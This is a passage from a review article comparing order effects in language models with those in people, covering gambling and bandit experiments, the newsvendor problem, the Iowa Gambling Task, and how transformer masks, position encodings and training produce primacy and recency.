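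The separate ratings are closer to Asch's experiment than the choice task is, although Hämäläinen treats the choice task as the closest. Each of Asch's students heard about only one person and made no comparison. In the separate ratings, the models did the opposite of what Asch's students did. GPT-4o resembled people only in the choice task.

### Does the human model fit language models?

If we apply the belief-adjustment model as Hogarth and Einhorn would to people, it wrongly predicts primacy in the trait ratings, because the six adjectives are few and simple and the language models gave one rating at the end. Asch found primacy in people, but the language models showed recency. The belief-adjustment model fits the guilt ratings more easily. A criminal case is arguably complex enough to call for step-by-step revision, which predicts recency with or without an interim rating, and both the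 people and GPT-4o showed this pattern. The belief-adjustment model does not account for GPT-4o's higher ratings after any interim verdict.

One could defend the model by assuming that language models revise step by step in every task. The model would then predict recency for both the guilt and the trait ratings. It would still not explain GPT-4o's choices between candidates, but it was never meant to, since it tracks only one belief about one case.

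That assumption needs some independent support, because judging "after each item" means something different for a language model than for a person. A person who hears the incriminating evidence first has an opinion by the time the exonerating evidence arrives, whether or not anyone asks for it. A language model given the whole case in one prompt has every item available when it answers and no earlier stated opinion to revise. When Bessis and colleagues asked for an interim rating, the model's first number became part of the prompt for its final rating, which created an anchor that a person would carry only in mind. The final-only and two-rating trials therefore differ in what the prompt contains as well as in when the judgement happens.

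Two papers also offer simpler explanations for the recency effect. Hämäläinen suspects that training models to predict the next word leads them to rely on nearby words. Bessis and colleagues suggest that in ordinary writing the later statement is often the update or the conclusion, so models learn to give it more weight. Neither paper tests its explanation. Bessis and colleagues also acknowledge that the last part of the evidence is always nearest the question, and suggest adding filler text to separate the effect of order from that of position in the prompt.

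Cases in which all the evidence points the same way would better test why a language model shows recency. Suppose it reads one damning fact and one mildly incriminating fact. If its recency comes from contrast, as in the belief-adjustment model, swapping the two should make no difference to the guilt rating. If the language model instead gives more weight to whatever is nearest the question, the rating should be higher when the damning fact comes last.

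Bessis and colleagues have also published their data, and the interim ratings would allow a direct test of the equation. Once the ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the change from interim to final rating gives the strength of the exonerating part in one order and the strength of the incriminating part in the other. The starting belief can then be calculated from the interim rating after the exonerating part. From these three values, the equation predicts the interim rating after the incriminating part, which can be compared with the actual rating. In the lender's case, the corresponding rating is the 0.70 after the pay rise, and the equation correctly predicts it from the other three ratings.

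## The order of past outcomes

A lender who has made hundreds of loans may not need to be told the odds of repayment, because the past loans give some idea of them. Choices like this are called decisions from experience, and the past outcomes they rely on come in some order. If an option's odds never change, the order carries no information. When a payoff arrived can still influence both people and language models, though often in different ways.

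### How people learn from payoffs

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of prospects. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one payoff from the prospect behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which prospect to play for money. Four of the six problems offered a gamble against a sure gain or loss of 3:

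| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

The students who sampled chose as if rare events were rarer than they are. They liked the first gamble, which seldom fails, and disliked the second, which seldom pays. People who read the odds tend to give rare events too much weight instead. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) describes systematic differences between the two kinds of choice across more than a decade of research.

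Some of this is due to sampling error. The students sampled only about 15 payoffs per problem, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the second problem, 18 of 25 never saw the payoff of 32, so they couldn't give it proper weight.

The order of outcomes also seems to matter. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and predicted the final choice from the average payoffs in each half. The later half predicted 75% of choices and the earlier half 59%. A recency effect like this would make people neglect rare events even after a long search, because a rare event probably didn't happen in the last few draws. But the students also decided when to stop drawing. If some stopped as soon as one button gave a run of good payoffs, the later draws would predict their choices better even if they weighted all the draws equally.

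The first payoff can also have a lasting effect on behaviour. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning*, found this effect in an analysis of more than 200,000 repeated choices and called it *outcome primacy*. It can account for much of the neglect of rare events.

A standard learning rule shows how primacy and recency can occur together. After each payoff r, the learner revises the option's estimated value V:

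new V = V + A × (r − V)

The learning rate A, between 0 and 1, sets how far each payoff moves the estimate. Suppose A is 0.1 and the option has paid 20 times. The latest payoff makes up 10% of the estimate, the one before it 9%, and so on. If the estimate started at zero, the first payoff makes up only 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 1.4%. Shteingart and colleagues assume instead that the first payoff replaces the starting value. Its share is then 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, more than the latest payoff's 10%.

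After a rare event, people's willingness to gamble can rise and fall in a wave that neither primacy nor recency explains. Plonsky and Erev (2017), in *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect of rare events*, found that people are fairly likely to take a gamble again right after it produces a rare win. They are least likely to take it two rounds after the win, and their willingness then rises for about 15 rounds before falling again. A rare loss produces a similar wave, but only when people also see what the other option would have paid. Without that information, someone who avoids the gamble after a bad loss learns nothing more about it.

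If people just gave more weight to recent payoffs, the influence of each payoff would decline steadily instead of in a wave. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, explain the wave by assuming that people look for patterns in the sequence. Just after a win, a person may recall that earlier wins were followed by ordinary losses. After many losses, the run starts to look like those that preceded earlier wins. Looking for patterns can't help when the odds are fixed, but sequences outside the laboratory often do have patterns.

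### Four tasks of 100 rounds

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with two low-cost models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each participant, human or model, got one of four tasks and chose between the same two options 100 times. They didn't know the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid.

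| Task | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 for certain | 90% chance of 1, otherwise −10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 for certain | 90% chance of −1, otherwise 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 8, paying in the same rounds as A | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 50% chance of 6 | 50% chance of 9, paying only when A doesn't | 3 | 4.5 |

The models got their past results in one of two forms. In the chat form, results built up over the conversation, much as they do for a person. In the record form, every prompt also listed all earlier choices and payoffs by round. Each model played each task 40 times in each form. Horowitz and Plonsky varied which option came first because the models, especially GPT-4o mini, tended to choose the first one. The table shows how often each group chose option B.

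| Task | Gemini, record | Gemini, chat | GPT-4o mini, record | GPT-4o mini, chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 85% | 90% | 82% | 71% |
| 2 | 16% | 14% | 33% | 49% | 28% |
| 3 | 96% | 67% | 77% | 59% | 91% |
| 4 | 61% | 50% | 53% | 51% | 65% |

On these averages, the models' choices look fairly similar to people's. Like people, the models usually took the gamble in Task 1 and avoided it in Task 2, as if the 10% outcomes were rarer than they are. They also chose B more often in Task 3, where it never pays less than A, than in Task 4, where it pays more on average but nothing in half the rounds.

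One simple rule is to pick whichever option paid more in the last round. In Task 1, the gamble's expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, slightly worse than a certain 0. But the gamble pays more than 0 in nine rounds out of ten, so a player using this rule would pick it 90% of the time. The player would seem to underestimate the chance of losing 10, even though the rule contains no estimate of that chance.

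Going by the average of all past rounds would help, but a player with a complete record would still often favour the gamble. The gamble's average is positive whenever fewer than one round in eleven was a loss. After 100 rounds, this is true about 45% of the time, which is about half as often as the last-round rule favours the gamble.

### Similar averages from different rules

Two made-up players show how the averages can mislead. In Task 1, one follows the last-round rule a little over half the time and guesses the rest of the time. The other recalls three past rounds at random and takes the gamble unless any of those rounds was a loss. The first takes the gamble in 71% of rounds and the second in 73%, both close to the human figure.

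After a loss, the first player takes the gamble only 24% of the time. The second takes it about 70% of the time, because the latest loss is just one of many rounds that might come to mind. People behaved more like the second player. After the gamble had lost 10, they chose it in 67% of the next rounds if they had just taken it and in 58% if they hadn't. The models rarely chose it straight after a loss, but one round later they chose it about as often as usual.

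Horowitz and Plonsky also counted how often each group's choices matched the last-round rule. Averaged over the four tasks, the models matched it between 78% and 91% of the time, and people 67%. These averages are hard to interpret alone, because someone who always took the gamble in Task 1 would match the rule 90% of the time without looking at the payoffs. The table below therefore also shows the match rate we would expect from a player who chose B at the observed rate but ignored the last round. It leaves out Task 3, where both options paid nothing in half the rounds and the rule gives no prediction after those rounds.

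| Group | Task 1, expected | Task 1, actual | Task 2, expected | Task 2, actual | Task 4, expected | Task 4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, record | 69% | 81% | 77% | 93% | 50% | 88% |
| Gemini, chat | 78% | 94% | 79% | 96% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, record | 82% | 98% | 64% | 76% | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 76% | 91% | 51% | 56% | 50% | 100% |
| People | 67% | 67% | 68% | 69% | 50% | 58% |

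In the first two tasks, people matched the rule about as often as they would have by ignoring the last round. They showed a modest recency effect only in Task 4. The models matched the rule more often than expected in every task, and in the chat form of Task 4 they followed it in every round. Following the rule there earns 3.75 per round, less than the 4.5 from always choosing B.

In Task 2, GPT-4o mini's chat choices match the last-round rule only 56% of the time, but they match *win-stay, lose-shift* 92% of the time. Under this second rule, a player repeats a choice that made a gain and otherwise switches. The safe option in Task 2 always pays 0 and the gamble usually loses 1, so a player who follows the rule switches almost every round and takes the gamble about half the time. GPT-4o mini took it 49% of the time, the highest share of any group. Judged by that average alone, it seems the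 best at finding the better option, but it was mostly alternating between the two. Win-stay, lose-shift also uses only the last round, so this is still a kind of recency effect.

The models showed no wave after a rare event. They also did not show *surprise triggers change*, a human habit in which a surprise seems to make people switch, even when it confirms that they chose well. In Task 1, people who had just avoided the gamble were more likely to take it next time if it had lost 10 (58%) than if it had won 1 (48%).

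In the record form, every past payoff was in the prompt, so forgetting can't explain the models' recency. The models could have added the payoffs up, but neither was a reasoning model and both had to answer with a single character, so they couldn't write out the calculation. Changing the temperature made very little difference.

In Horowitz and Plonsky's study, chance determined which payoff came last. A stricter test of order effects would show a model the same payoffs in two different orders. The histories that Ge and colleagues gave their models would suit such a test.

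### An early win that sticks

With different feedback, models can stick with an option for much too long. In a two-armed bandit, a player chooses between two slot machines with unknown odds and sees only the chosen machine's payoff. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, presented this as a space game in which each visit to Planet X or Planet Y might yield gold. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025, and a DeepSeek model. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition.

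In one version, both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, so neither was the better choice. On the first round, the models almost always went to Planet X, which the instructions mention first. They then tended to settle on one planet. At the least random setting, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its visits to one planet in 97% of its games, Gemini in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%.

The average shares don't show this. In one setting, DeepSeek visited each planet exactly half the time on average, and people in an earlier experiment also split about evenly. But the standard deviation of that share across games was 0.45 for DeepSeek and 0.18 for people, where the maximum possible is 0.5. DeepSeek's average was even because it visited X almost exclusively in some games and Y almost exclusively in others.

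Wang and colleagues conclude that the models amplified the listing order into a stubborn preference. The listing order did largely determine the first visit, but an early win may have determined which planet a model settled on. A player who starts with X, switches after every miss and stays for good with the first planet that produces a win would end up on X in 57% of games and on Y in 43%. That player would switch three times per game on average, or after about 4% of all misses. The real figures are close: at the least random setting, Gemini went to X 61% of the time, and both Gemini and DeepSeek switched after 3% of misses. Wang and colleagues don't test this rule, but if it is roughly right, being listed first gave X a modest advantage and the first win determined which planet the model settled on, which would be a form of outcome primacy.

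We also can't tell whether X had an advantage because it was named first or because of its letter, since no version of the game named Planet Y first. The same problem affects the version with unequal odds, in which X was always the better choice, paying out 75% of the time compared with 25% for Y. At the least random setting, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds and earned close to the maximum. They would have started with X whatever the odds, so a version in which Y was better would have been a harder test.

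To explain the stubbornness, Wang and colleagues fitted the choices using the earlier learning rule and a choice model like the one described with it, but without a position term. With equal odds, the learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, so each new result changed the estimates only slightly. The choice model's decisiveness coefficient was almost exactly 5, the highest value they allowed.

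Even at that limit, the fitted rule predicts too much switching. If a model values its current planet at the true rate of 0.25 and the other at 0, the log-odds of staying are 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, or a 78% chance. The rule therefore predicts a switch about one round in five, far more often than the models switched at the least random setting. The models may have tended to repeat their last choice regardless of the outcome. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a term for this tendency in future work.

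Horowitz and Plonsky's models dropped the gamble after one bad round, whereas these models mostly stayed with the same option after a miss. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Horowitz and Plonsky's models saw what the other option had paid, which gave them a reason to switch. They were also a generation older, and losing 10 is worse than finding no gold. Changing these factors one at a time could show which of them matters.

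### Inventory orders and recent demand

In the newsvendor problem, a shop must decide how much to order before it knows how much it will sell, and leftovers are worthless. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4 from 2023, GPT-4o from 2024 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the basic version, demand was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300 units, and each unit sold for 12 francs. The best order is 225 units if each unit costs 3 francs, but only 75 if each costs 9 francs, because each sale then earns less and each leftover loses more. The models played 15 rounds and learned the actual demand after each one.

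Demand in one round does not predict demand in the next, so a shop that knows the range of possible demand has no reason to react to the last round. People often react anyway, which researchers call *demand chasing*. The models chased demand much more often than people did. When the low-margin product came first, GPT-4o always moved its next order towards the demand it had just seen after the largest quarter of forecast errors. GPT-4 did so 86% of the time, Llama 69% and people 17%. When the high-margin product came first, the figures were 83% for GPT-4o, 93% for GPT-4, 75% for Llama and 38% for people.

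Most of this gap exists because people usually left their order unchanged. They made no change after 72% of the large errors in one sequence and 59% in the other. When the high-margin product came first, 91% of the changes they did make were towards demand, much like GPT-4's. The prompt called for a "new ordering decision" in every round, which may have encouraged the models to change their orders.

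Random variation also produces a little apparent chasing, because an unusually high order is likely to exceed demand, and the next order is likely to be lower whatever the demand was. This could push the rate slightly above 50%, but not to 80% or 100%. However, when the high-margin product came first, GPT-4o moved away from demand 83% of the time after small errors.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the order of the products mattered. They argue that early experience anchored later behaviour. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4 moved towards demand at about the same rate before (77.5%) and after (80%) the switch from the high-margin product to the low-margin one. This evidence is weak, because a model that always chased demand would give the same result whichever product came first.

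Comparing the same product across the two sequences is more informative. The average orders below are approximate and come from the paper's scores for how far each model moved from average demand towards the best order.

| Model | High-margin product first in the game (best order 225) | High-margin product second | Low-margin product first in the game (best order 75) | Low-margin product second |
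|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 181 | 184 | 172 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 180 | 172 | 158 | 179 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 150 | 160 | 157 |

If early experience acts as an anchor, orders for the high-margin product should be lower when it comes second, and orders for the low-margin product should be higher when it comes second. Only GPT-4o fits both predictions. Its low-margin orders were about 21 units higher after it had played the high-margin product, even further from the best order of 75. GPT-4 fits one prediction, and Llama's differences are small and in the opposite direction to both. With ten repetitions of each condition and different demand sequences, differences of a few units could easily be chance. GPT-4o's 21-unit difference is less likely to be chance, but it doesn't establish a general tendency.

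Giving a model a formula can limit both effects. In another version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues told the models how to calculate the best order quantity and raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 units. GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best quantities. GPT-4 was also close, though it sometimes calculated the right number and then adjusted it. Llama made calculation errors and ordered about 1,002 units when the best quantity was 1,125.

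### Shuffled decks

The Iowa Gambling Task has more options and less obvious payoffs. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay $100 per card, but their penalties lead to a net loss. Decks C and D pay $50 per card and lead to a net gain. Penalties are frequent but smaller in A and C, and rare but larger in B and D. The usual score is the number of draws from C and D minus the number from A and B.

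A model that tends to pick certain letters will seem to have learned which decks are good if the good decks always have those letters. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, therefore used all six ways of placing two good decks among four positions. They tested four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model strongly favoured one deck on its first draw.

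Shuffling reduced the effect of prompt order, but the models' chance of choosing the good decks still depended on the decks' position. The models also favored decks with rare penalties, including the bad deck B, which again suggests that they gave too little weight to rare losses.

Shuffling the decks balances out a model's preference for one position only on average over many games. A model that always opens with A will begin with a good deck in three of the six arrangements and a bad one in the other three, so its habit favours neither kind overall. But within any one game, the habit still determines which deck the model learns about first. A company that runs a purchasing agent once has no other runs over which this effect could average out.

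How much the first draw matters can depend on the prompt. Ho and colleagues were mainly studying emotion, and in some games they had the model imagine a scene that would make it angry. In rounds 21 to 40, the model scored significantly lower in the angry condition than in the neutral one if its first deck was bad, but there was no significant difference if its first deck was good.

Qwen2.5-7B, when prompted to reason briefly before each draw, seems to have ignored payoffs altogether. It scored exactly zero over the first 40 rounds of every neutral game and finished with neither a profit nor a loss. Taking the decks strictly in turn would produce this result. If the model did this, its entire strategy was to follow the order of the list, and shuffling the list would not change that strategy.

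### Models that outperform people

Models have also achieved some of their best results on the same gambling task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 in each of three tasks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, and the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from 2025. All five beat people on the Iowa task. All but GPT-4o came close to two well-established strategies for balancing the search for better options against the use of known ones.

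Models also generally did better than people at sorting cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, a task in which recent feedback deserves more weight than old feedback. In a betting game with stated odds, however, Gemini scored below people, and all five models adjusted their bets to the odds less than people did.

In the Iowa task, Li and colleagues found that the models relied more than people on the accumulated past. They report this as a higher learning rate. In their rule, a high rate means that old payoffs keep their influence for longer, which is what the low rates in the bandit study mean under that study's rule. Both studies therefore describe models that old payoffs influence for a long time, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models used little besides the last round.

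Differences between the tasks explain some of this disagreement. In the Iowa task, a player who finds a good deck and stays with it does well, so the persistence that looked stubborn with two equal planets becomes an advantage. In Horowitz and Plonsky's first two tasks, the options differ by only 0.1 per round, and even the average of all past outcomes often favors the wrong one. The instructions may also explain part of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues, whose prompts follow Li and colleagues' versions, told the player that some options are worse than others and that avoiding them is the way to win, which encourages a search for stable differences. Horowitz and Plonsky gave no such hint.

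However, a high score doesn't rule out order effects. Of the two good decks, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the one with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with frequent small penalties. People chose the two about equally. Both decks have the same expected value, so these preferences don't show up in the score. In the same way, a model could settle on whichever good deck paid first and still score nearly as high as possible.

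The models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, even in the two papers from 2026. The clearest evidence for the last-round rule comes from two low-cost conversational models that were limited to one-character answers. A 2026 model that can add up a list of payoffs before it answers might behave quite differently, at least when the whole list is in its prompt.

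## What in a model's design and training produces order effects

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that have the whole prompt available when they generate an answer. Any order effect must therefore come from how the network combines the parts of the prompt or from tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers have proposed several causes of each kind and tested some by changing the network.

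### Tokens, attention and the causal mask

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* updates every token's numbers with a weighted average of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. This lets the token "200" represent the payoff of a 50% gamble. The network computes its answer from the last prompt token's numbers.

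The *causal mask* restricts each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). Developers need the mask because they train models to predict the next token, which would be trivial if the network could use later tokens.

Because of the causal mask, the network processes two options differently even in a very short prompt. If the gamble comes before the sure $90, the network encodes the gamble without any information about the $90, but it can use the gamble when it encodes the $90. Swapping the options reverses this. This asymmetry makes an order effect possible but doesn't determine which option benefits.

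### How early text gains influence

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the causal mask favours early text. In a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence on every later token approaches 100% as layers are added, regardless of content.

For example, suppose each token in a three-token prompt draws equally on itself and every token before it. After one layer, each token makes up a third of what the last token contains. But the second token now contains some of the first, so in the next layer the first token contributes both directly and through the second, and its share of the last token rises with every layer.

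Real models don't end up ignoring everything but the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this with *residual connections*, which add a token's existing numbers to the result of the attention step. The last token then keeps more of its own content. The table shows how much of the last token's content comes from each of tokens 1, 2 and 3. In the right-hand column, each layer keeps half of the existing content and takes half from attention.

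| Layers | Attention only | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 10 | 99.8%, 0.2%, 0.0% | 90%, 8%, 2% |

With residual connections and three layers, the middle token has the least influence, a small version of the U-shaped curve for human recall. With ten layers, the first token dominates again, because a fixed half-and-half split between the residual connection and attention only delays the collapse of influence onto that token. Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore estimated the split separately for each layer of real models. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

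The U-shape doesn't require any training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) measured how strongly each input token affects a network's final state. It found the U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and a trained version of the same network kept the overall shape. The paper doesn't claim that this measures how well a model retrieves a fact, and it is even less direct evidence of which option a model prefers.

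"Early" and "late" here refer to positions in the whole prompt. In a typical test, the prompt starts with instructions and ends with the request for an answer, so both gambles lie in between. The mask may still give the first gamble more influence than the second, but the difference should be much smaller than the dominance of token 1 in the table. The residual connections mainly preserve the influence of the last token, which belongs to neither gamble.

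Wu and colleagues also tested their theory by training small attention-only networks. Each network received eight labelled items, followed by a query, and had to give the label of the matching item. During training, the match was equally likely to be in any position, so the data did not favour one. The networks still did better when the match came early, and adding layers increased this advantage. Because the experimenters changed the depth but not the data, this is direct evidence that the architecture can produce primacy.

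### Position encodings that favour nearby text

Transformers also need *position encodings* to represent where each token is, and some of these reduce the influence of distant text. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score for each token of distance. The more common RoPE rotates each token's vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Wu and colleagues found that both reduced the early advantage in their small networks, though the distance penalty reduced it much more than RoPE did.

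The mask favors early text and the penalty favors late text, so the net effect depends on the strength of each. For an attention-only network with t layers and a penalty of m per token, Wu and colleagues calculate that influence peaks about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens before the end. With 24 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is 228 tokens back, so in a 60-token prompt the earliest text would have the most influence. With m = 1, the peak is 14 tokens back, which might fall on the second gamble. Two models with the same mask but different penalties could therefore show opposite order effects.

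RoPE's gradual decay is unlikely to explain order effects between neighbouring lines. Wu and colleagues analyse the slowest-rotating part of the encoding, which turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The decay depends on the square of the total angle, which is only about four millionths for two gambles 20 tokens apart. Other parts rotate faster and could distinguish neighbouring lines, but their effect is harder to predict.

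### Changing the mask in a choice between two answers

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the attention mask in full-sized models. The models had to pick the better of two answers to a question, with the better answer either first or second. In one condition, the researchers blocked attention between the two answers, so the model encoded the second without information about the first. The table gives accuracy on reasoning questions.

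| Model | Attention between answers | Better answer first | Better answer second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Normal | 80.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Blocked | 43.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Normal | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | Blocked | 60.7% | 44.1% |

A model that favours the first answer picks the better answer more often when it comes first. Blocking the link from the first answer to the second made Llama favour the second answer instead of the first, but it strengthened Qwen's preference for the first. So this link affects position bias, but the direction of the effect depends on the model.

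The Qwen result is more reliable than the Llama result. The normal Llama model scored 65.3% when the answers came in random order, but it should have scored about 73%, midway between its other two figures. The figures in that row are inconsistent, so the size of Llama's change is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues also built a version in which each answer can draw on the other and the network assigns positions by relevance instead of by place in the prompt. They prove that the order of the answers can't affect its output. This confirms that a transformer can get information about order only through the mask and the position encoding, but it doesn't show why a model uses that information to favour the first or last answer.

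Models from the same family can favour different positions. On the full set of questions, Qwen 1.5 4B was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110B version was right 87.2% and 75.7% of the time, respectively. Wang and colleagues observe that larger models tend to favour the first answer and smaller ones the second. Wu and colleagues' theory roughly predicts this pattern if larger models have more layers, but larger models also differ in many other ways.

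### Training on short- and long-range recall

The training data also affect which end a network favours. When Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data where the match was always first or last, the networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst when the match was in the middle. The networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning.

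Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle* that primacy and recency effects are both adaptations to what training requires. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to recall the whole list in any order, and the other was to recall only the last one to seven words.

The models that learned to recall whole lists became nearly perfect at it, but they strongly tended to start with the first word. They didn't copy this habit from the correct answers in training, which were in shuffled order. Training on the last few words produced recency. After training on both tasks, the GPT-2 models had U-shaped recall, while the Llama model still recalled nearly everything but started from both ends of the list.

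Salvatore and colleagues then trained two other kinds of network to recall whole lists. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder processes each item using the items before and after it, was about equally likely to start recall at any position in the list. This suggests that one-way processing produces primacy, although T5 differs from the other networks in more than its mask.

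The experimenters also disabled the attention layers with the strongest *attention sink*, a pattern in which the first token draws a large share of the attention whatever its content. The advantage for early words disappeared and recall of whole lists got worse, but recall of the last few words didn't change significantly. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms.

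### Both effects without attention

Mamba is a language-model architecture without attention. It updates a fixed-size internal state with each new token, keeping some of the old state and adding new information. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked whom Mike likes. The model recalled the first and last facts best and those in the middle worst.

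To find the source of the primacy effect, Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels (separate parts of the internal state) that retain early information for a long time. In the three layers with the most of these channels, they set the channels' retention to zero at the first fact. Recall of the first fact fell sharply, but disabling the same number of randomly chosen channels left it largely intact.

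The recency effect is easier to explain, because later facts have gone through fewer updates. If a channel keeps 99% of its content at each token, it keeps 90% after 10 tokens and 37% after 100. Putting random words between the list and the question reduced recall across the whole list, especially for the latest facts, as this explanation predicts.

Attention can therefore produce these effects but is not required for them. Mamba, the recurrent network and most transformers all pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

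### What a model retains from a repeated game

In all these experiments, the model only has to retrieve an item, not make a decision based on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined models that had to act on earlier moves in a game. In each round, the model and an opponent simultaneously chose A or B. The prompt listed the payoffs and all earlier moves. The opponent's odds of playing each letter never changed, so only the number of times it had played each one mattered.

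The researchers used *probes*, simple statistical models that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers, to identify the opponent's moves from Llama 3.1 70B. In round 15, probes needed the least training to identify the first and last moves and the most to identify the middle ones. This shows which moves were most accessible in the network, but not which ones affected its choice.

Other results in the same study suggest that information a probe can easily read may have only a weak effect on what the model does. A probe could also read a fairly accurate estimate of how often the opponent played each letter. Choosing the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the model's internal numbers to represent a different opponent, its choices moved towards the appropriate reply in only around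 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

The estimates also changed less and less as the game went on. Early updates were about the right size under Bayes' rule, but later ones were too small, so early moves continued to influence the estimates more than later ones. Hogarth and Einhorn make a similar assumption about people who judge a long series of evidence.

### A preference for certain letters

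Some apparent order effects come from the options' labels rather than their order. In Sobotka and colleagues' game, the models usually gave the best reply a high probability, often above 90%, when it was action A, but a much lower one when it was action B. When the experimenters changed which letter came first, the models still gave the extra probability to A.

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) finds that moving the options changes a model's exam answers mainly because the model has a prior preference for certain letters. An option's position in the list has a smaller, less regular effect that depends on the model and the task. GPT-2 models consistently choose "A", and in *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao looked for the internal components responsible. In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked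 for the components behind positional bias in Qwen2.5 models choosing between two financial options.

In the choice model, a letter preference is a second constant, c, added to the log-odds of whichever option is labelled A. An ordinary swap test keeps the label A first, so it measures b + c. If the tester puts B first, the same procedure gives b − c. Suppose the results are 1.0 and −0.6. Then the position effect, b, is 0.2 and the letter preference, c, is 0.8, so most of the 1.0 measured by the ordinary test comes from the letter.

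Preferences for particular option letters don't explain all order effects. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio results barely changed when the labels were random, and which letter stood for which verdict made no difference in Huang and Zhang's forced choices. A fixed preference for A also can't explain why some models favour the first of two good options but the last of two poor ones.

Much of the evidence on letter bias comes from the probability of the first token in the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that a model's written answers might not share this bias. This makes little difference for most experiments on gambles, because the models had to reply with a letter.

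### From recall to preference

In people, limits on memory seem to increase the effect of order on judgements. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested how strongly a number, or anchor, influenced people's judgements when it came before or after the other information. Meanwhile, the 175 participants had to remember either a two-digit or a six-digit number. The early anchor had more influence than the late one, and remembering the six-digit number increased this difference. The effect of position was also larger in people with less working memory, at 0.61 standard deviations in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest.

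Remembering two one-line gambles doesn't strain a language model's memory. Salvatore and colleagues' models could recall 64 words almost perfectly and still tended to start with the first word, so a model can favor one end of a list without forgetting the rest.

Remembering an option better doesn't necessarily make it more attractive, since a clearer memory of a bad gamble should count against it. To connect recall with choice, we need an extra assumption about how the model values options it represents less clearly.

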